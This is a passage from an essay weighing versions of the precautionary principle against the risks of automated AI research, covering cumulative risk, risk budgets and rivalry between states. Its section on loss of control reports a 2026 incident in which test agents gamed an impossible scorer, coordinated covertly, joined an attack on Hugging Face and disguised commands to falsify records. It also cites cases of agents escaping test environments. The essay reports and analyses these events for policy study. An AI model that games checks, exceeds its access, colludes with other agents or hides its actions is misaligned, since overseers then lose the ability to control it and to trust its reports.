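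Even existing people would want different things. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain most from early superintelligence, because they have less time to wait or less to lose. Jones also finds that poorer people have more reason to gamble. Häggström objects that AI companies have asked almost nobody's permission to take the risk. He wants voters to decide after an informed campaign, but he doesn't think everyone should have a veto, which would block nearly every large project.

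A one-year pause does not meet the condition of "little to gain" if we take it literally, because most of us would care very much if AI would have saved even a small fraction of the 62 million people who die in a year. But Gardiner applied the condition to climate change by comparing what precaution would sacrifice with the catastrophe it might prevent, and a short pause meets the condition on that reading. The number of lives lost to the pause is probably well below 62 million in any case, because new medicines need clinical trials and time to reach patients, as Bostrom points out. A permanent ban does not meet the condition for anyone who expects AI to make lives much longer, but it does for someone who expects only greater wealth and already has enough.

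### Is loss of control realistic?

Häggström argues in three steps that people could lose control of AI. First, it is possible to build a machine far better than humans at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world. Second, people could build one fairly soon. Third, unless they take great care over its goals, it may pursue aims that conflict with human welfare. He considers the second step the most debatable. Some critics reply that a machine without a body can't do much harm, but AI systems already use the internet, and they could persuade or pay people to act for them.

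This gives the threat a mechanism, which is one part of Resnik's test of plausibility. The other part is whether anything similar has happened before. The closest case so far was in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

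OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the exercises had accidentally been made impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages in a system they used to install software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

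The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, so they weren't mainly looking for those. They expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the answers, and the attack seems to have been meant to reveal how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, the check the agents were trying to evade didn't exist. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised a command it ran, though only on a small scale.

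The incident is good evidence for part of the mechanism. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. Nobody had told them to cooperate, but some risked failing their own exercises to get information for the group. Their goal was a passing score, and unauthorized access, allies and false records were useful for getting one. They had no hatred of people or grand ambition. If much more capable systems pursued larger goals in the same way, people could be in serious danger.

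The attack is weaker evidence that people could lose control permanently. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to govern anyone, and their activity wound down after many of their runs ended. The attack didn't depend on AI systems improving themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* also describes one agent that called the plan malicious and declined to take part.

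The investigation had limits too. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report marks any important removals. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe the agents as often unreliable. They also admit they considered whether their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

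According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. These cases show that the problem extends beyond one week at OpenAI. The count doesn't give a failure rate, because we don't know how many agents behaved well. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

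Bostrom suggests that developers should often move quickly until they have a highly capable system, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. Researchers would make rapid progress during the pause because they could study the system itself under controlled conditions. In his model, the system can't cause a catastrophe until people launch it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. If future systems can also escape during tests, a pause before release comes too late to remove the danger, and restricting the research that produces such systems looks more attractive.

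A realistic threat may still turn out to be impossible. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found that ignition was very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". We now know it couldn't have happened, but the physicists were right to check because they didn't know that at the time.

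Loss of control meets Gardiner's fourth condition in this modest sense, because the threat has a coherent mechanism and parts of it have already occurred on a small scale. People who doubt, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that AI will suddenly exceed our ability to control it can accept this and still think the full sequence unlikely, but they would find it harder to argue that nobody needs to consider it.

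### Does restriction guarantee anything better?

If losing control of AI is a realistic possibility, continuing automated AI research could end in human extinction or in a future that people no longer govern. Hardly anyone could accept either outcome, so continuing meets Gardiner's condition that the outcomes be unacceptable. But his principle also requires an alternative whose worst outcome people could accept.

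Bostrom would question whether the cautious option has an acceptable outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if *nobody* builds it, everyone dies. On this view, everyone alive today would also die under the cautious option, only later.

This is a serious point about the value of medical progress, but I don't think many people would call the ordinary human condition unacceptable in Gardiner's sense. People who expect to die at 80 still raise children, make plans and leave things to others, and extinction would end all of that.

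A more practical difficulty is that the restrictions that give up the fewest benefits of AI also guarantee the least protection. A one-year pause gives up little, but if developers then resume as before, it may only postpone the worst outcome by a year. A permanent worldwide ban would prevent that outcome for as long as it held, but it would give up the most. It might also require powerful surveillance and enforcement, which Bostrom fears could move the world in a totalitarian direction. In that case, the ban's own worst outcome might also be unacceptable.

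The probability and realism conditions have the same result for every restriction, so the table compares only what is lost and what is guaranteed under each one.

| Restriction | Does it give up little? | Is its worst outcome tolerable? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Yes | No, because the research continues | Fails |
| Joint one-year pause with no conditions for resuming | Yes, compared with a catastrophe | Only if the year is enough to make the research safe | Probably fails |
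| Halt or evaluation gate in one country | Yes, if it is short | No, if a rival's research is also a realistic threat | Fails unless the rival stops |
| Verified joint restriction until developers can show that the research is acceptably safe | Yes, if that takes a few years | Yes, if every country complies and the evaluators can tell | Passes |
| Permanent worldwide ban | Not if AI could make lives much longer | Yes, if governments can enforce it without oppression | Fails for most people |

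A restriction that doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions may still be a good idea. A reporting duty would help a government learn about the danger, and a one-year pause could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by half a percentage point. Both fail the conditions only because neither secures a tolerable minimum.

The one restriction that passes works only if the countries that could do the research agree to it and can check on each other, and if evaluators can recognize a safe system, which Häggström doubts they can do at present. If they never learn how, the restriction becomes a permanent ban. Even a ten-year wait would deny the benefits to many 80-year-olds, though it would only delay them for most 30-year-olds.

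## Do versions reserved for catastrophe give clearer guidance?

Only one restriction met all of Gardiner's conditions, and it needs the agreement of every country that could do the research. A simpler way to limit the precautionary principle is by the size of the harm. As we saw with Steel's test, this removes most of Sunstein's examples of paralysis. But a precaution might still lead to a catastrophe itself, and writers who propose catastrophe-only versions deal with this problem in very different ways.

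### Sunstein's principle, from expected value to the worst case

Sunstein (2006), the best-known critic of the strong version, proposes his own precautionary principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. He argues that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future, and sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. His main example is climate change, but he also applies the principle to avian flu and terrorism.

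In its mildest form, the principle only requires officials to do ordinary cost-benefit analysis without the common mistake of dismissing a catastrophe because it is unlikely. Suppose a danger has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a billion people. Its expected toll is 100,000 deaths, so a precaution that removed the danger would be worth taking even if it delayed medicines and 50,000 people died as a result.

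A stronger form gives catastrophic losses extra weight. A disaster that kills a billion people is probably more than a thousand times as bad as one that kills a million, because it would also destroy the hospitals and governments that survivors of a smaller disaster could rely on. If officials count each death in the larger disaster double, the expected toll rises from 100,000 deaths to the equivalent of 200,000. They should then accept a precaution that would cause 150,000 deaths, which they would otherwise have rejected. The extra weight would also lead to more cautious policies in Jones's models. But somebody has to choose the weight, and in this example that choice determines whether officials should accept the precaution.

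The most cautious form applies when the probabilities are unknown. If the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is between 10,000 and a million deaths, so a precaution that causes 150,000 deaths could prevent far more deaths than it causes, or far fewer. In such cases, Sunstein lets officials use maximin, within the limits described earlier.

Every form of the principle also requires officials to consider a precaution's costs and the new dangers it creates, and to look for the cheapest way to get the protection they want. These limits keep the principle from being self-contradictory. They also make it more like a checklist for careful cost-benefit analysis than a rule, and officials who want to slow automated AI research and those who want to speed it up could apply it equally sincerely.

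Sunstein has a separate principle for irreversible harm, which justifies paying something now to keep options open until people know more.

### Taleb's principle, which forbids any risk of ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposes a much stricter rule. If people suspect that an action could cause severe harm to the public worldwide, nobody should take it without "scientific near-certainty" that it is safe, and its proponents bear the burden of proof. The rule covers only *ruin*, meaning a loss that nobody can recover from, such as human extinction.

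Taleb and his co-authors decide where ruin is possible by looking at how harms are distributed. Adding one person to a large crowd hardly changes its total weight, however heavy that person is. Wealth is different, because a single billionaire can own more than everyone else in a stadium put together. Some harms, such as heart attacks, resemble weight because no single day accounts for most of a year's total. Pandemics and financial crises resemble wealth because one event can do more damage than all the others combined. The rule applies to harms like these when they can also spread around the world.

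On this basis, Taleb and colleagues leave small amounts of nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis, because its accidents are local and scientists have studied them for decades. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, because the modified genes can spread irreversibly to wild plants.

Advanced AI is more like the crops than the power station. A developer can copy a system in moments, and thousands of companies may depend on the same model. Systems can also influence one another, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. But harm can spread without ending in ruin. Computer viruses have spread around the world, and people cleaned them up.

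The verdict on crops shows that the rule can require giving up possible benefits because of a weak suspicion. Defenders of modified crops say the crops could reduce hunger. Taleb and colleagues compare this argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty, and blame hunger on bad policy instead. The comparison assumes that the crops carry a risk of catastrophe, which the defenders deny.

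Taleb and colleagues argue more convincingly that distrust of climate models is a reason for more caution, though people who distrust the models often conclude that governments needn't act. If a bridge can carry 10 tonnes and a lorry weighs about 8, an error of 1 tonne in the estimate does no harm, but an error of 3 tonnes could bring down the bridge. So someone who considers all forecasts about AI worthless can't use that as a reason to relax. But the same doubt applies to forecasts of what a restriction would do.

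### How small risks add up

Much of the case for Taleb's rule rests on repetition. Suppose an action carries a probability *p* of ruin. The chance of surviving it once is 1 − *p*. If people take the same risk *n* times and the results are independent, the chance of surviving every time is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one ruin is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each trial carries a 1% risk of ruin, the cumulative chance of ruin is about 10% after 10 trials, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. As long as the risk per trial stays the same, the cumulative chance approaches certainty, and a smaller risk only delays this. At a risk of one in ten thousand, it takes 10,000 trials to reach 63%.

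Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. A person who accepts a "one-off" risk because it is small has the same reason to accept the next one, and the one after that.

Each new generation of AI systems could be a trial in this sense, but the formula fits AI badly, partly because there may not be many trials. If the dangerous period lasts ten generations, a 1% risk in each adds up to about 10%, which is alarming but far from certain.

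The risk will also change from one generation to the next. If it starts at 1% and safety research halves it each time, the total risk never reaches 2%, however many generations follow. If it instead doubles each time because the systems become more capable, the total passes 50% with the sixth generation. Whether repetition leads to ruin depends on whether safety improves faster than the danger grows, which the formula doesn't determine.

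The trials are not independent either. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the usual training methods always produce systems that turn on people, and a 99% chance that they never do. The first generation carries a risk of 1%, as before, but the risk over a hundred generations is also 1%, because either every generation turns on people or none does. Real AI systems probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Developers reuse methods and code, so later systems share many flaws with earlier ones, but a flaw may do no harm until a system is capable enough to act on it.

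A few safe generations of AI are only weak evidence that the next will be safe. Taleb and colleagues call inferring safety from past survival the Russian roulette fallacy, because nobody would call a giant revolver with many chambers safe just because it didn't fire last time. They overstate the point slightly, since survival is some evidence. But suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that every generation carries a 2% risk and that none carries any. After five safe generations, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen only from 50% to 47%, and after fifty it is still 27%. The evidence for AI is weaker than this calculation assumes, because a weak system's safety is less evidence about a strong system than about another weak one.

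A different problem is that the formula also applies to a world without advanced AI. If nuclear war and engineered diseases carried a combined 0.1% chance of ruin each year, the chance of ruin within a thousand years would be 63%. If AI could remove those dangers at a one-time 10% risk of ruin, building it would make ruin less likely. Aaronson hopes for something like this. Taleb and colleagues distrust such trades because they think a new intervention against one threat usually creates others.

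 But this is a judgment about interventions, and the arithmetic of repeated risks doesn't supply it.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But this makes a 90% chance of ruin no worse than a 0.001% chance, even though anyone forced to choose between them would take the 0.001%. Taleb and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating some risks as practically zero, but they still can't rank two options that both carry a risk of ruin that isn't practically zero.

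A formal rule by the philosopher Martin Peterson has the same gap. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the decision-maker rules out every option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level. The rule doesn't determine which of the remaining options to choose, and it leaves no options if all of them could end that badly.

### Hartzell-Nichols's limit on precautions

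The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols adds a limit on the precautions themselves. Under her catastrophic precautionary principle, a precaution against one catastrophe must not create the threat of another. This is the most important here of the principle's eight conditions, which cover what counts as a catastrophe, how much people need to know about the threat, and which precautions are appropriate. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, but it is different from Sunstein's principle of the same name.)

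Hartzell-Nichols (2012), in *Precaution and Solar Radiation Management*, applies this to proposals to cool the planet by reducing how much sunlight it receives or absorbs. She argues that if a form of this technology threatens catastrophe, it can't be an appropriate precaution against climate change, even though climate change threatens catastrophe too.

She also sets out a procedure in which officials draw on all the available information, assess how likely the harmful outcomes are in different scenarios, list the possible precautions and how well each would work, and name who is responsible for carrying them out. Assigning responsibility is useful for AI because a developer, the company that rents chips to it and the government could each wait for the others to act.

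Her limit bars a government from preventing one catastrophe by risking another, regardless of their relative sizes or probabilities. If climate change were almost certain to kill billions of people and a way of dimming the sun had a 1% chance of doing so, refusing to use it would be hard to defend.

| Version | Trigger | Evidence required | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein | A possible catastrophe, even an unlikely one | Probabilities where they exist; maximin in some cases where they don't | Cost-effective precautions, after counting their costs and side effects |
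| Taleb and colleagues | Ruin that could spread worldwide | Suspicion is enough, and proponents have to show near-certain safety | Don't take the action |
| Hartzell-Nichols | A threat of catastrophe | All available information, with an assessment of likelihoods | Effective precautions that don't threaten another catastrophe |

### Manson's competing catastrophes

Manson's objection is to what he calls the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require precautions. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain the objection by comparing it to one against Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended belief in the Christian God as a precaution, because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. His critics answered that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe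 in order to be safe. If so, believing as a precaution could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

Precautions might also cause catastrophes. Fossil fuels might cause catastrophic warming, so the catastrophe principle requires a ban. But an immediate ban might cause an economic collapse that ends in nuclear war, so the principle also forbids the ban. Similarly, AI might destroy humanity, but halting AI research might prevent a discovery that would have saved humanity from a plague.

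In 1984, the philosopher Hans Jonas advised giving more weight to the "prophecy of doom" than to the "prophecy of bliss". His advice helps when one side warns of disaster and the other promises wealth, but not when both warn of disaster.

Turner and Hartzell point out that requiring more evidence, the obvious way to repair the principle against Manson's objection, creates a *threshold problem*. If a government requires too much evidence, the principle no longer applies when the science is uncertain, which is the situation it was meant for.

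The less evidence a government needs before it acts, the less it knows about which action would work. It might take the possibility of losing control of AI seriously without knowing whether it would do more good to limit chips, automated research or AI systems' access to the internet. A "precautionary measure" can also mean giving up an activity, making harm less likely, reducing the damage or repairing it afterwards, though nobody would be left to repair anything after human extinction.

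Turner and Hartzell suspect that the principle sounds plausible only because it is vague. Lauren Hartzell later wrote one of its most detailed versions, under the name Lauren Hartzell-Nichols. Her eight conditions and her procedure answer several of the earlier complaints, particularly that nobody knows who has to act.

### Can a plausibility threshold separate the threats from AI?

The usual answer to Manson is to apply the threshold from Steel's test and require a "scientifically plausible mechanism" for catastrophe, a phrase Boyer-Kassem quotes in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*. This rules out vengeful gods and most of the other invented threats. To avoid setting the threshold arbitrarily, Steel proposes that a government first decide how much safety it wants, then use the lowest standard of evidence that doesn't make the principle contradict itself.

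Loss of control passes a test of this kind, as we saw. The competing threat is that a hostile state dominates the world. To do so, it would have to get far ahead in AI, turn its lead into military or economic power that others couldn't resist, and use AI to watch and control people so closely that nobody could remove it from power.

History supports the beginning of this story more than it supports loss of control, since states with better weapons have conquered others many times. The end has less support, since the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't take over the world, and every empire so far has lost territory or collapsed. But nobody has had AI systems that could replace disloyal soldiers and officials, so the past is a limited guide. On balance, domination passes the test about as well as loss of control does.

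Steel's method doesn't help much here. If the evidence for loss of control and for domination is equally good, any standard of evidence admits both threats or neither. If the evidence for one is slightly better, the lowest consistent standard may be just high enough to exclude the other, so a small difference in evidence decides the whole policy. Someone who found loss of control a little more credible would halt the research, while someone who leaned towards domination would race.

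The OECD describes a similar difficulty in energy policy. It writes that with catastrophic climate risks approaching, the main question is "what the actual precautionary choice would be", not whether to apply the principle.

If both threats pass, Taleb's version gives the firmest answer, but only if domination doesn't count as ruin. In that case, developers have to stop, even if a rival continues, because they can't show with near-certainty that automated AI research is safe. If domination could be permanent and therefore counts as ruin, a halt also carries infinite expected harm, so comparing expected harms no longer favours either option. Taleb and colleagues would probably still lean towards stopping, because they prefer removing a dangerous activity to countering it with a new one, such as racing a rival. They also recommend barriers that keep failures local. For AI, this could mean isolating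 systems from one another and not running every essential service on the same model.

Under Sunstein's version, officials would compare the two dangers using whatever probabilities they had. If they had none, they might turn to maximin and choose restriction because extinction is worse than tyranny. But if the rival continues its own research, it could also lose control, so restricting alone could still end in extinction. Maximin then gives no clear reason to prefer restriction. Taking costs and side effects into account, officials would favour measures that reduce one danger without adding much to the other, such as evaluations with short delays and better protection against theft.

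Hartzell-Nichols's version rules out racing as a precaution against domination, because racing creates a threat of losing control. It also rules out halting alone as a precaution against loss of control if the halt creates a threat of domination. A government that halted might object that its rival, not the halt, creates that threat. If we accept this objection, the principle permits a halt but not a race. If we don't, the remaining options are joint restrictions that each side can verify, along with evaluations and safeguards that don't give a rival the lead. A government whose rival refuses to cooperate would then have only the evaluations and safeguards, which may not be enough to prevent either catastrophe.

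## Should precaution judge each step or the whole course of development?

Most versions of the precautionary principle require a government to act once a harm is bad enough and likely enough. To apply this threshold, an official first has to decide whether to assess one training run, one generation of AI systems, or everything developers will build over the next twenty years. Small risks add up, as Taleb and colleagues' formula for repeated risks of ruin shows, so this choice can determine whether the government has to act.

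### Twenty generations that each pass

Suppose developers are going to build 20 generations of AI systems. Each generation has an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government forbids anything with a 5% chance or more.

| Generations built | Risk from the latest one | Total risk from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 11 | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% |

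Two officials can agree on all the facts, apply the same 5% risk limit and still reach opposite decisions. One assesses each generation as it comes and approves all 20, because each one's 0.5% risk is far below the limit. The other assesses the whole series before it starts, finds a risk of about 9.5% and forbids it.

The total risk from successive AI generations grows only if each generation brings new dangers rather than sharing a single flaw with the others. New dangers are likely if each generation is much more capable than the last.

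The philosopher Johanna Thoma examines this kind of case in *Time for Caution* (2022). She argues that a precautionary principle is effective only if it governs a series of choices over time, because a risk big enough to trigger it has usually built up over many choices. She adds that even such a principle leaves room for delay, although precautionary principles appeal to people partly because they seem to stop governments from putting off action.

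One reason is that thresholds are vague. In the example, the total passes 5% with the eleventh generation, but nobody would know a real risk that exactly. If the risk per generation could be anywhere from 0.3% to 0.7%, the total might pass 5% as early as the eighth generation or as late as the eighteenth. Between those points, a minister can always say that one more generation makes no clear difference.

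People also tend to ignore risks they have already survived. After ten generations without a catastrophe, the remaining ten carry a combined risk of only 4.9%. An official who considers only the remaining risk would approve the rest of a series she would have forbidden at the start.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies Thoma's argument to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. She is commenting on a paper by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne about the ways humanity might survive powerful AI. One of these is a ban, and Vredenburgh asks whether politicians could arrive at one by reasoning carefully about precaution.

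Vredenburgh argues that what the precautionary principle recommends depends on whether politicians consider AI decisions one at a time or together. A single decision to develop or use an AI system adds only a tiny risk and may bring large benefits, so the principle will probably favour going ahead. If politicians consider all such decisions together, it will probably recommend caution. They can't choose an option that is right on both views, because the two views recommend different things, and the principle doesn't specify which to use. Vredenburgh expects culture and politicians' time horizons to determine which view they take, and the record on climate change makes her pessimistic.

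She overstates one step of her argument by writing that the principle is likely to *require* development when politicians consider a single choice. A precautionary principle requires nothing until its threshold is reached, and below that threshold ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours going ahead. This makes little practical difference, because a government that approves each system on its benefits will still end up with all of them.

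### Why not always use the widest scope?

Judging the whole course of development seems more honest, since a catastrophe is just as bad whichever generation of AI causes it. But the philosopher Seth Lazar points out that if we could never run repeated small risks of serious harm, we would have to give up many activities we normally consider permissible. Suppose one car trip in 10 million kills a pedestrian. A country whose people make 10 million trips a day should expect about one death a day, yet few people would conclude that nobody may drive.

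A country can survive its road deaths, so Lazar's point has less force against a risk of extinction. But the widest scope also has no obvious limit. AI research depends on faster chips, which depend on decades of physics. An official who adds up the risks of every step that led to advanced AI would have to include work that nobody wants to restrict.

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, find a similar difficulty in the common practice of ignoring very small risks. Suppose a factory's fumes are certain to kill one of the million people who live nearby. Each resident has only a one-in-a-million chance of being killed, so a regulator who considers each person separately and ignores risks that small would ignore a certain death. Applying the cutoff to all risks together requires more information than anyone has. Their later paper, *Can a knowledge threshold save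 the de minimis principle?* (2022), quotes two critics, Aven and Seif, who still find the practice "meaningful and useful".

Engineers handle scope by making a limit stricter when it covers less. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives an example from American rocket launches. Regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic releases and blast pressure. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same overall. Aviation regulators similarly set limits per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators set them per reactor-year.

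To keep the total risk from 20 generations below 5%, a government would need to limit each one to about 0.26%, and every generation in the example would exceed that limit. But the government would have to know in advance that there will be 20 generations, because the limit for 100 would be about 0.05%.

A yearly limit avoids this problem, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that 12 months might suit AI companies' business cycle. Unlike a limit per generation, a yearly limit would also account for AI acceleration. If developers build three generations a year at 0.5% each, the yearly risk is about 1.5%. If automated research lets them build twelve, it is about 5.8%, which is over the threshold. At three a year, however, the government would approve each year's development, and the whole series would still carry the 9.5% risk.

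### When harm builds up gradually

In the example, a single AI system causes the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this a *decisive* risk, meaning the possibility of an abrupt event that destroys humanity or ruins its future. She contrasts it with *accumulative* risk, where many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

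She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, riots break out among people who no longer trust one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

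The scope problem is worse here because a single system may carry no risk of catastrophe on its own. Suppose each of 20 AI systems is harmless alone, but any two of them have a 0.05% chance of setting off a disastrous chain of failures together. There are 190 pairs, so if the chances are independent, the total risk is about 9%. A test of any one system in isolation would correctly find no danger. Even if an official measured the risk that the twentieth system adds to the other 19, the increase would be less than one percentage point, well below the 5% threshold.

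Gradual harm may also come without useful warnings. Vredenburgh compares it to the years before a financial crisis, when banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure prompted stricter rules until the whole system had become fragile. Cappelen and his co-authors think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban on powerful AI. Vredenburgh agrees about decisive risks but doubts that accidents would come early enough for some accumulative ones. She also objects that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of an accident would use the victims as a means to an end.

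Kasirzadeh recommends that separate bodies monitor different parts of society and share what they find, along with central oversight of the most advanced AI. Vredenburgh suggests something like the stress tests central banks use to see how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Both approaches would assess the condition of the whole system, which no assessment of a single product can do.

Kasirzadeh's scenario shows how such a collapse could happen but doesn't establish how likely it is. Critics object that past societies have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the world is now far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that damage spreads than that it becomes permanent.

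### A budget for the whole series

A government could set a *cumulative risk budget*, a limit on the total risk from all generations. With a budget of 5%, developers in the example would have to stop after ten generations. If they halved the risk of each one to 0.25%, they could build all 20, so they would have a reason to make their systems safer.

*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget for a single AI system. The budget limits how much risk the system's data, hardware and models may each contribute, and estimates of how much each is using are continually updated. To judge the whole course of development, a government would have to do the same for successive generations of systems, which is much harder. Even for one system, AI companies' safety frameworks mostly judge risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons one at a time and often don't explain how to judge the total, according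 to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

The budget also needs fairly exact probabilities, which precautionary principles were supposed to make unnecessary. An error of a quarter of a percentage point in the estimated risk per generation could raise the number of generations allowed from 10 to 20 or cut it to 6. A company that wants to continue has an incentive to choose the lower estimate.

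Someone outside the companies should therefore track the total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set such limits, and Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation the regulator decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable. A single limit also has to cover all developers together. If five companies each had their own 5% limit and reached it, the combined risk would be about 23%. Regulators also need to measure risk from a fixed starting point. If they compared each new system with a world that already contained the previous one, they would record only the latest increase and miss the total.

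The biggest difficulty is that a later government could point out that the first ten generations caused no catastrophe and allow another 5% risk. Five governments that did this in turn would also run a combined risk of about 23%. Yet the later government has a reasonable argument, because a risk that people have survived can no longer hurt them. The argument is much weaker for accumulative risk, because the damage from earlier systems remains, and a society that has already lost much of its trust can withstand less further loss. The case for counting past risk is therefore strongest for accumulative harm, which is also the hardest kind to measure.

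### A policy adopted in advance

A government could choose a policy for the whole series before it starts, instead of approving generations one by one. Building all 20 carries a 9.5% risk and fails the test, while building ten and stopping carries a 4.9% risk and passes. Choosing a policy for the whole series comes closest to what Thoma thinks a precautionary principle has to be, because it governs conduct over time.

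The policy works only if later governments keep to it. When developers want to build the eleventh generation, the government will face a risk of 0.5% and large benefits, as its predecessors did ten times before. A parliament can usually repeal what an earlier one passed. The earlier parliament could make this a little harder by letting permission expire after each generation, so that a later one would have to vote to continue. The research would then stop if politicians did nothing, but not if a majority wanted to go ahead.

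It isn't obvious that today's government *should* bind later ones, which will know more. If safety research had reduced the risk to 0.01% per generation by then, ten more generations would add only about 0.1%, and stopping would give up a lot of benefit for little protection.

*Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), a conference paper about the early pandemic, recommends distinguishing between options by whether people could still intervene later to prevent the worst outcome, which would leave later governments some freedom. A government could then judge each generation of AI separately as long as it could still stop development. Before it lost that ability, it would have to judge everything that might follow as a whole. Someone would have to recognize that point before it passed, and automated research might approach it faster than officials could review the evidence.

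### Treating automated research as one activity

AI systems that automate research help to build their successors, whereas one car trip doesn't cause the next. An official who approves one generation of these systems makes later generations more likely, and should count part of their risk too. This gives officials a reason to judge the whole course of development, whatever their time horizon.

How much of the later generations' risk should count against approving the first depends on how likely each generation is to lead to another. Suppose nobody would have built the later generations in the example without the first. If each generation that causes no catastrophe has a 95% chance of leading to the next, approving the first carries a risk of about 6.2%, so the first generation fails. If the chance is only 50%, the risk is about 1%, and it passes.

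This connection also limits how much research should be judged together. Physics research from decades ago contributed to AI too, but stopping one physics project today would hardly change what AI companies build next year. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026, so people still do much of the work that connects one generation to the next. The case for treating the research as one activity gets stronger as that share rises.

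To judge the whole course of development, a regulator could license a company's entire program of automated research, with evaluations along the way, instead of approving each system separately. The regulator would need authority over work inside the company as well as its released products, because a system can help build its successor without being released.

This approach requires her to predict what later governments will do, though not to bind them. If she expects them to stop the research when it becomes too dangerous, she can approve the next generation largely on its own merits. But if she expects them to keep approving new generations, she has to include the risk of those approvals in her decision now.

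## What if restriction lets a rival state pull ahead?

A rival state's government is harder for a regulator to predict than later governments of her own country, and she has no authority over it. Many people who accept that automated AI research is dangerous still oppose slowing it down, because they expect a rival to carry on and overtake their country. In the United States, they have China in mind.

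### Two different harms

The argument from rivalry has five steps.

1. Restriction slows AI research in the country that adopts it.
2. The rival state keeps going.
3. If the restriction lasts long enough, the rival overtakes and builds superintelligence first.
4. The rival then either controls its system and uses it to dominate other countries, or loses control of it, which is the catastrophe the first country was trying to prevent.
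5. So a country that restricts alone becomes weaker without becoming safe.

A rival that has lost control of its system can't use it to rule anyone, so the two halves of step 4, which people often treat as one, can't both happen. An official who fears both has to divide the probability between them. If there is a 30% chance that the rival loses control, there is at most a 70% chance that it dominates the world.

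Domination by a rival and loss of control over AI also call for different responses. Staying ahead protects a country from domination, but it reduces the danger of losing control only if the leader is more careful than the rival. Sharing safety research would make the rival's system less likely to escape, but might also help the rival use that system. If the rival is going to lose control anyway, the first country's restriction does not remove that danger.

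A Chinese official could use the same five steps to oppose restriction in China. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when the head of an American AI company proposed a slowdown in September 2026, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

### How much time does a lead buy?

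Step 3 depends on the size of the lead. The United States has 74% of the world's computing power, according to a White House report cited in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). But Chinese companies have learned to get more out of each chip. Data from Larridin, which measures AI use, suggest that some Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at around a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models are still better at the most complex tasks, which probably include most AI research.

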